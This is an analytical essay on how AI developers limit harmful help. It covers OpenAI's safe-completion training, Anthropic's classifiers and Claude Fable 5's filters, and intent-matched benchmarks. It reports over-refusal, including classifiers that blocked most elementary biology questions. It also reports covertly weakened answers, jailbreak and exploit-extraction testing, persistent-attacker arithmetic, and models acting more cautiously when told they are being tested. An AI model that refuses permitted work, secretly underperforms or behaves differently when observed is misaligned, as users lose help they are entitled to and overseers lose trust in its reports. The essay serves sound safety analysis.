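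The human reviewers provide a useful check because the AI graders and the training both relied on OpenAI's own idea of a good answer. The reviewers also thought the safe-completion models better balanced helping and avoiding harm. Answers they considered clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the product pair. The average safety ratings changed much less, from 2.51 to 2.57 out of 3 in the controlled pair and from 2.46 to 2.59 in the product pair. OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on office-type work, so they may not have recognised dangerous technical details.

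None of these tests included a persistent attacker. The researchers graded each answer separately, but a user who gets a general answer can keep asking for a little more detail.

### How people react to a partial answer

Users may also find a partial answer easier to accept than a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot answers each. Participants chose topics from a list and read a question with an assigned motive. For "How do vaccines work?", the participant might play a medical student researching an assignment, or someone writing a speech that falsely claimed vaccines were harmful. Each participant played four innocent roles and four harmful ones.

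GPT-4o had written the answers in advance, in five styles:

- a full answer
- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered related information
- a partial answer, with general information but no actionable detail

Each participant saw four full answers and one answer in each of the other styles. Sometimes the full answer went to the innocent role and the restricted answer to the harmful one, and sometimes the reverse. After each answer, participants rated qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration on seven-point scales.

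Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Among the restricted answers, partial ones lowered positive ratings the least, by less than half as much as flat refusals did, and the two other kinds of refusal fell in between. How well the answer matched the participant's expectations made the most difference, and the assigned motive made almost none overall. However, participants reacted worse to a restricted answer when they were playing a harmful role than when they were playing an innocent one.

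Zheng, Hu and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on writing thoughtful refusals rather than on detecting intent. The ratings are better evidence for writing thoughtful refusals than for putting less effort into detecting intent, because they measure how people feel about an answer, and a company has no reason to care whether a malicious user is satisfied. The questions were also so mild, including one about the benefits of a balanced diet, that a full answer would rarely have been dangerous. The participants were playing roles, so they didn't need the information and may not have noticed what was missing.

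The partial answers in this study also differed from OpenAI's because GPT-4o had instructions to appear cooperative while staying vague, and never to mention that it was holding anything back. Participants nevertheless rated these answers as more transparent than flat refusals. GPT-5 tends to be more open. When it received the fireworks question in engineering terms, it apologised, named the details it wouldn't provide and explained why. That is closer to the study's refusals with reasons or alternatives, which participants liked less than the partial answers. Telling users what is being withheld may therefore lose some goodwill, but it lets them know that they should look elsewhere. OpenAI's human reviewers still usually found GPT-5's answers more helpful than o3's, so the loss seems tolerable.

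Models rarely learn to give partial answers unless developers train them to. Zheng, Hu and colleagues found that nine language models from before GPT-5, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used partial answers less than other ways of refusing. They also tested six AI graders of the kind that developers use in training. These often ranked partial answers last, so training with them would teach a model to avoid the way of refusing that people liked best. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern in 18 models that accept images as well as text. The best model gave a safe completion in only 12.9% of cases, and most models tended either to refuse too much or to risk giving harmful help.

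### What experts lose

Limiting the answer works well when honest users need less detail than dangerous ones. A worried car owner needs to know roughly how thieves operate, but not the exact procedure a thief would need. However, an expert may need the details that the policy withholds. For example, a security engineer who has to prove that a flaw is real needs a working demonstration of it rather than a general description of such flaws.

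GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question withheld all the electrical values and suggested working under a licensed pyrotechnician. It also told the user to get the manufacturer's data sheet, which would contain many of the missing values. This would delay a professional by a few minutes, but a dangerous user could follow the same advice. Withholding the values therefore prevents harm only if the extra step deters some dangerous users. If it doesn't, the values would have given them little extra help, and the model could have supplied them.

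In biology, the details can matter much more to both kinds of user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. OpenAI therefore restricts help with problems such as a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. But experiments often fail in legitimate laboratories too, and a researcher there may need the same correction as an attacker.

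OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests how much help cybersecurity defenders lose to safeguards. With its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit. With Daybreak Blue, a less restricted configuration for selected defenders, it completed 92%. Safe-completion training is only one of the standard safeguards, so the figures don't show how much of the difference it caused.

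General answers can also be unsafe. Benchmarks such as *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) test whether models adjust their help when a task's purpose changes.

### Changes since GPT-5

OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as GPT-5's. The changes OpenAI has reported since then mostly extend the method to new situations and adjust how strict it is.

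By September 2026, OpenAI was applying the idea to actions as well as text, with tests of "agentic safe completions" that grade both. GPT-6 Astra can operate other software for a user, so it could do something harmful before writing a polite final message. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, keeps this category of tests.

OpenAI has also made the limits depend more on the user. It trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. In cybersecurity, the stricter boundary rules out most of the dual-use help the model normally gives. OpenAI also tests the model on conversations about violence and self-harm in which no single message reveals a harmful purpose but the whole conversation does. Intent and identity therefore still affect how much the model will reveal, although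 the original method aimed to rely less on guesses about the user.

OpenAI has also renamed its measure of how often a model's output is "not unsafe", which it calls the "safe completion rate" for GPT-6 Astra. An answer passes if neither it nor the model's actions break the policy. A flat refusal therefore passes, so a high rate doesn't show that the model gave useful partial answers. OpenAI measures refusals of harmless requests separately, and reports both measures for its biology tests. The figures below are for the models without the classifiers normally used with them.

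| Model | Safe on severe-risk prompts | Safe on dual-use prompts | Doesn't over-refuse benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

Safe completion evidently didn't remove the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused about 30% of the benign prompts. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were much more willing to help with harmless biology, but their safety scores slipped. GPT-6 Astra comes closest to doing well on everything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals across OpenAI's general tests, but in biology it over-refuses slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The models also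 differ in much besides their safety training, so the table can't show which changes produced the improvement.

A new model can also answer requests that its predecessor had learned to refuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test made up of requests for help evading biological screening. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers were apparently blocking requests that the early variant would have answered without them.

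## Classifiers that block categories of action

A classifier has a narrower task than the main model, so it can block requests that the main model would answer. It only has to decide whether a request or an answer belongs to a forbidden category, and a company can retrain it without changing the main model.

### From written rules to a threshold

Anthropic described its method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" here is a set of written rules about what to block, separate from the document that guides Claude's own behaviour. Building a classifier takes four steps:

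1. Staff write the rules, which describe the harmful content and also the permissible content.
2. A language model uses the rules to generate a large number of example requests and answers. The researchers add variations of these and a large pool of ordinary, harmless material, so that the classifier doesn't learn to react to every mention of chemistry.
3. They train a smaller model on the examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful.
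4. They choose a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a newer set of Anthropic classifiers. For most comparisons, they adjusted each classifier's threshold until it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how well it resisted attack.

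### Checking every conversation cheaply

Anthropic's original system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Because the second classifier didn't have access to the prompt, it could miss harmful answers that looked harmless on their own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation as the model writes it. This classifier was harder for attackers to get past, but it cost 50% more to run.

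To save money, they put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. In the final version, the cheap check is a probe, a simple formula that uses the main model's activations. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates

z = w·a + b,

where a is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers set in training. A higher z means that the text is more likely to be harmful.

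Training a probe to work during an answer is difficult because each example has only one label, for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those sentences wherever they appeared. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weighted each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's score for that token. A token with a z of 2 counts about 55 times as much as one with a z of −2. Harmless openings therefore have little influence on training, while confident false alarms are penalized heavily. They also averaged z over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block.

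If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

Suppose the probe gives 2, the larger classifier gives −3 and the threshold is 0. The final score is −0.25, which is below the threshold, so the classifier has corrected the probe's false alarm and the answer continues.

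Anthropic tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests. The table compares this system with the earlier designs. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

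| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

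The new system costs 3.5% as much to run as the older classifiers. If those classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the chatbot, as the original ones did, the new system would add a little under 1%.

Most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came before the new techniques, since the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for this comparison. The last attack figure in the table is also weak evidence, because it rests on one successful attack in about 198,000 attempts. In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found a way to get detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid testing programme did manage this against the version without a probe, with substantial effort and automated tools.

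### Why rare misuse produces so many false positives

Even if a classifier refuses only 0.05% of requests, most of those may be legitimate, because malicious requests may be much rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, 10 of them malicious, and that its classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. It would block about 10 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about one in 1,000 blocked requests would be malicious.

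If the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.05% of legitimate requests, the number of false alarms would fall to about 500, but still only roughly one in 50 blocked requests would be malicious.

In the same example, suppose the company lowers the threshold so that the classifier catches 99.9% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 3% of the others. For every million requests, it blocks another 20,000 legitimate ones and stops an average of 0.09 more malicious ones. That is about 220,000 more false positives for each additional malicious request stopped. By the earlier rule for weighing benefit against harm, the change is worthwhile only if one misuse does more than about 220,000 times as much harm as blocking one legitimate request. Help with a weapon of mass destruction might meet that standard, but help with breaking into a small website almost certainly wouldn't.

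Falling back to a weaker model makes a wide margin easier to justify. If the weaker model's answer is 90% as useful, a blocked user loses only a tenth of the benefit, and the break-even ratio drops to about 22,000. But the fallback doesn't help a user whose task only the stronger model can do, and the weaker model's answer might also help a malicious user a little.

This arithmetic holds only if attackers try just once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated blocks can draw attention to an account, but a high catch rate on single requests is a poor guide to how well a classifier stops a persistent attacker.

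### The four cyber categories of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with much stricter safeguards. Anthropic gave it classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competing one. In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

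| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reasoning | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water system | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in); developing exploits | Security professionals do this daily, but it imitates an attack | Block until better access controls exist |
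| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Mostly useful for defence | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing security updates | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Even the prohibited category includes some legitimate work. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise avoiding detection and moving data out of a network, but it blocks both because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

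One boundary classes finding a software flaw as high-risk if other widely available AI models couldn't find it, and as low-risk otherwise. The same request can therefore become less dangerous over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found it then would have given an attacker a great advantage, but every security scanner now detects it. This is a sensible way to define uplift, but a classifier would struggle to apply it because it would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

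The early tests suggested the classifiers missed little. One outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the tester added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. In a paid testing programme, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on attacks and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test.

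To get this protection, Anthropic used a much wider safety margin than in any of its earlier launches, which means blocking some requests that are probably harmless. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a request that gets slightly past the boundary is likely to be one of these.

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded to Amazon's report with an export-control order. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and it classed the behaviour as routine defensive work inside the margin that gave attackers nothing new. It still worked with the government to train a new classifier. This blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging, so honest programmers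 lost some help.

### What happens when a classifier fires

At launch, a blocked request went to Claude Opus 4.8, which was then Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current procedure. The system reruns the request on an Opus model, tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes back. Changing back may trigger another block if the original request is still in the conversation.

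Users can turn off automatic switching, and a block then pauses the conversation. Developers who connect their own software to Fable must set up the fallback themselves, or their software receives a refusal. Anthropic allows no fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Opus also has its own classifiers, which may block a request again.

To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model has written anything. Users pay even when the classifier blocks an honest request by mistake. Anthropic chose these three classifiers because they had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

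### The dispute over hidden limits

At launch, Fable 5 would also give deliberately weaker help, without telling the user, when it detected requests to help develop leading language models, such as by building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic disclosed this limit in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and abilities. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers and developers reacted angrily within hours of the release.

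*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the passage from the system card. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or making small changes to the model. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It wanted to avoid speeding up AI development at companies that might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it expected the most worrying developers to ignore the ban.

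Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, was more concerned about the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology potentially frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views, and said the hidden limit was the damaging part.

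A practical argument for hiding a safeguard is that someone trying to get past a filter can learn from each visible block and adjust the next attempt. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards must withstand this kind of probing, and that building them to do so takes time. A hidden safeguard could cover a narrower range of requests and be ready sooner, with very few false positives.

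But users can't report a false positive that they don't know about, so Anthropic would have had trouble finding its mistakes. Outsiders also couldn't easily tell if the limit grew. People are poor at noticing when a chatbot is holding back, as shown by the participants who rated deliberately vague answers as fairly transparent. A visible fallback leaves an honest user with a weaker model's answer, while a hidden limit may also lead them to spend days building on bad work. Although the limit affected only 0.03% of traffic, anyone working on machine learning had reason to doubt every answer. Several AI safety researchers couldn't tell whether their own projects would trigger the limit and hesitated to use the model.

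Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised for making the wrong trade-off. It said it would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user, but warned that users might see more false positives. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon reported being switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader thought the work was still good after the switch and wouldn't have noticed the change without the message.

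Willison welcomed the new policy but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Fable 5.2 still falls back, now to Opus 5, on a narrow set of tasks, including large-scale training infrastructure and AI chip design.

### Biology, from almost everything to research

The visible filters caused much more everyday trouble, especially in biology. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided this was no longer enough because the model had become much better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might use it for dangerous research. In one test, Mythos 5 outperformed AI models designed for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

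Fable 5 therefore launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer asked the model "What is protein?" the day after the launch and triggered a switch to the weaker model. The question no longer did so by the time the article appeared.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a more systematic test that one person ran in June. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions for AI models, and sent each one separately to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, while Opus answered them all.

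| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The overall figure depends on the choice of subjects. In the four subjects related to biology and chemistry, the classifiers blocked 43 of 60 questions, or 72%. Fifteen questions per subject are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate for high-school biology could be as low as about 80%, and the rate for computer security could be as high as about 20%. The test also covers the classifiers at only one point in time. Still, the blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes, which would be of almost no help to anyone trying to make a weapon.

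The computer security questions asked for knowledge, which Anthropic's cyber rules class as benign, and the classifiers let them through. In biology, by contrast, the system nominally filtered by action but responded to little more than the subject, so it treated a school exam much like a laboratory protocol.

Anthropic had expected these false positives. It says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This is a reasonable defence for people who used Fable 5 for other subjects. Biology students lost little compared with a delay, as long as Opus answered them instead. But in the 120-question test, which used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, a block produced an error message and no answer, and the tester warned that one such error could halt a larger automated task.

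In August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They generated new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research. After the update, users could get Fable's help with understanding symptoms, interpreting laboratory results and studying biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

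A company can make a classifier block fewer requests just by raising its threshold, without making it more accurate. Anthropic didn't publish the share of harmful requests that the new classifier missed. But the launch version had blocked so much elementary biology that Anthropic could probably remove most of the false positives without giving up much protection.

### Changes through Fable 5.2

The cyber classifiers became less restrictive in September with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that allowed Fable to look for software flaws, but requests to develop exploits, carry out penetration tests or search compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus.

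Anthropic's test results give some idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and Opus completed the tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap of about five percentage points is therefore probably due mostly to this fallback to Opus. It would be larger for someone who worked only on security.

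Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

If these reductions multiply, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did before the September changes, and about 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did at launch. These are rough estimates, because Anthropic measured the reductions in different products and at different times. Anthropic hasn't said how many requests the classifiers now block. At launch, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of requests in the Sonnet 4.5 trial, because a session can contain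 many requests and the earlier system covered only weapons of mass destruction.

Professionals still encounter many blocks. Anthropic tells people who use Fable for routine cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates and doesn't recommend it for professional biology research or drug development.

### Who is doing the work

Better training can stop a classifier from flagging a question about giraffes as dangerous research. It helps much less when the classifier identifies the task correctly but the person has a good reason to do it, such as a penetration tester developing an exploit. Blocking the tester is also a false positive, even though the classifier worked as designed.

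Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful work in high-risk dual use differ in their context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A bank might hire a tester to break into its network, and the tester could send the same requests as a thief. Even a classifier that interpreted every request correctly could not determine whether the bank had agreed, and the thief could forge a contract as proof.

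The same problem arises in biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic points out that sophisticated attackers can exploit this overlap by disguising dangerous work as ordinary research.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a filter with much less computing power than the model it protects can't always distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

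A company could loosen the rules for high-risk dual use and help some attackers, or keep them strict and turn away professionals. Anthropic has chosen strict rules for Fable until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows to be trustworthy.

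## Tests that change the purpose and keep the task

Within a conversation, a refusal system can treat a penetration tester and a thief differently only if it responds to what each says about their purpose. Ordinary safety tests can't show whether it does, because they usually contain one set of harmless prompts and a separate set of harmful ones. If the harmless prompts are about cooking and the harmful ones about explosives, a model that refuses every mention of explosives gets a perfect score without considering purpose. The model could also be reacting to the wording of the harmful prompts, which may be more technical or blunt.

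When a test uses only harmful prompts, a model that can't do a task looks the same as one that declines it. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, therefore pairs each harmful task with a legitimate one, such as paying a bribe with paying an authorised invoice. Models completed the legitimate task in 2,733 of 3,300 cases, and in about 10% of those they also took a harmful action in the matching harmful task. In the other 567 cases, a harmless result on the harmful task is weak evidence that the model was cautious.

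Matched prompts keep the task the same and change the purpose. Suppose a user asks how to tell whether several accounts on a forum belong to one person. In one version, the user says they are a moderator enforcing a ban. In another, the user gives no reason, and in a third, the user says they want to find a former partner who has blocked them. A model that filters by topic would treat all three alike, while one that responds to purpose would help the moderator most and the third user least. This tests only how a model responds to a stated purpose, which may be false.

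### How OpenSafeIntent works

*OpenSafeIntent*, released in July 2026, contains 115 sets of this kind. Each has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version, which makes 805 prompts in all. The researchers built the sets in stages:

1. They started with unsafe prompts from a public dataset. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each summarised the underlying task and labelled the type of harm, such as fraud, and the type of help, such as troubleshooting. The researchers kept the tasks on which the two models agreed, and GPT-5.4 invented more for rare combinations.
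2. GPT-5.4 wrote the three versions of each task, with instructions to keep the level of detail and complexity the same.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the purpose of every prompt. GPT-5.4 rewrote those that seemed too innocent or too malicious, and the researchers discarded sets that still failed. They also removed near-duplicates and sets whose versions didn't match.
4. GPT-5.4 paraphrased the dual-use prompts.
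5. Four computer science undergraduates reviewed the result. They found that the three versions shared a topic in every set, that about 98% of the dual-use prompts had both innocent and harmful uses, and that about 93% of the sets sounded natural.

Twenty models then answered the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers for helpfulness and harm. The researchers calculated two safety scores. Average safety is the share of all answers that are safe. For safety across a whole set, let S be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Each set then scores

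S(benign) × S(dual-use) × S(malicious),

so one unsafe answer reduces the set's score to 0. The model's overall score is the average over all the sets.

Suppose two models each answer four sets, or 12 prompts, and each gives three unsafe answers:

| | Safe answers in set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Average safety | Whole-set safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 75% | 75% |
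| Model B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 75% | 25% |

Model A has trouble with one task, while Model B has trouble with most. Every model scored lower on whole-set safety than on average safety, as expected, because whole-set safety can never exceed the average. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, is more informative. Their average safety was similar, but GPT-5.4 stayed safe across more of the sets.

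A model that refused everything would score 100% on both measures, so a high score on either doesn't show that a model adjusts to purpose. The researchers therefore also multiplied each answer's helpfulness by its safety, much as OpenAI's safe-completion reward does. The models averaged 0.42 out of 1 on this score, and the best, GPT-5.4, reached 0.56. Malicious prompts lower these scores because a safe answer to them can offer little help, but the average for dual-use prompts alone was still only 0.48.

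When a model answered both the benign and dual-use versions safely, its score was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. So most of the loss on dual-use prompts came from unsafe answers, and very little from excessive caution. Zheng and colleagues found that explaining the purpose made a much larger difference, but all their requests sounded harmful, and their checklist was more demanding than a general helpfulness score.

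Models were safest when users asked for plans and procedures, and less safe when they asked for explanations or troubleshooting. The models may have learned to be careful with anything that looks like instructions, but a good diagnosis of a failure can be just as useful to an attacker.

### Small changes in wording

The paraphrases test whether a model treats the same dual-use request consistently across five wordings. On average, models answered all five safely in 53% of sets, all five unsafely in 21%, and only some safely in 25%.

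Some of these flips could be chance, because most of the models ran at default settings, which make answers vary between runs. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of wording from chance. They gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in its original form and in four reworded or translated forms, with randomness set as low as possible. For two of the models, they also sent the original wording five times. The answers often differed in phrasing, but none changed from safe to unsafe. But when the form of the request changed, 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form.

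No type of rewording was reliably the most dangerous, and in most cases where rewording had a statistically clear effect, it made models safer. In a separate set of 250 harmless prompts, models answered between 6% and 18% in the original form but refused them in another. The test used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the rates may be out of date, but the pattern fits o3's answers to the two fireworks prompts.

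### General answers and safer tasks

*OpenSafeIntent* also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. Outright refusals were too rare to analyse.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Share of these that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

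High-level answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones. An answer without steps can still point out a system's weak spot or explain the mechanism an attacker needs to understand. In the forum example, an overview of how people link anonymous accounts would help the user looking for a former partner. Advice on reporting a suspected ban evader to the moderators would be more specific but much less useful for stalking.

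The table doesn't prove that recasting a task makes an answer safer, because the models chose how to answer each prompt. They may have recast the requests that had an obvious safe alternative and given general answers to the more dangerous ones. Still, the gap is large enough that it's a poor idea to assume a vague answer is safe.

This matters for safe completion, which relies heavily on general answers. OpenAI's policy permits general information about wrongdoing, so its graders might have passed some of the answers Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked as unsafe. If those answers were harmful, developers should reward models more for finding a safer task that meets a legitimate need, and less for merely leaving out details.

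### Noticing a risk and still answering unsafely

A model may give an unsafe answer because it fails to detect the risk, or it may detect the risk and still reveal too much. To separate these cases, the researchers showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers, and asked whether the right response was an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal. If the model selected an unrestricted answer, they counted the original mistake as a failure to detect the risk. Otherwise, they counted it as a failure to carry out the right policy.

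Both kinds of failure were common, and their proportions varied widely even among models with similar safety scores. GPT-5.4, which had safe-completion training, more often identified requests that called for a limited answer but gave unsafe details anyway. This is plausible because a safe partial answer has to stay within the limit throughout, while a refusal takes only one decision.

However, asking a model how cautious to be hints that caution may be needed. Some models may have detected the risk only because of the question, so the test may overstate how often they detected it the first time.

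Without mentioning caution, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, asked 25 models to restate the aim of each prompt, and separately sent the same prompt as an ordinary request. They then compared an abstract version of each harmful aim with a version with more concrete context, using only the pairs in which the model had correctly identified the aim both times. The refusal rate was 17.5 percentage points lower for the more concrete version. The rate of unsafe help was about 11 points higher, though that increase was uncertain in one of the two statistical analyses.

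So a model can often state a harmful aim correctly, yet the wording still affects its answer. The evidence is weaker for models that fully understood the prompt. When Wang and colleagues kept only the pairs with perfect restatements, the drop in refusals shrank to 6.4 points, which could be chance. The AI graders also made errors. In an audit weighted towards borderline cases, they matched human reviewers on 77% of refusal labels but only 40% of scores on a five-point safety scale.

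A model that fails to detect a risk needs better training in detecting it. If a model detects the risk but still includes too much in its answer, checking the finished answer should help more, either with a separate classifier or by having the model review its own draft.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Two of the models tested on *OpenSafeIntent* were also used to build it. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and ranked first in combined safety and helpfulness. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which checked the prompts and graded all the answers, ranked second. Both were among the strongest models tested and may have earned those ranks, but the prompts and grading standards may also have favored them.

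The four students checked the grading on a sample of answers from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. For dual-use prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated harm about 0.7 points lower than they did on a scale from 0 to 3, so the true rates of unsafe answers may be higher than the benchmark reports. A different AI grader might also give different results, since *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that how much graders disagree depends on the subject and the definition of safety.

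Artificial prompts can also make models look more careful than they are. When *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) added a note telling four models that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation, refusals rose by 13.8 percentage points on harmful prompts and 3.9 points on benign ones. Prompts written by an AI model don't carry such a note, but the model being tested might still recognise some of them as tests.

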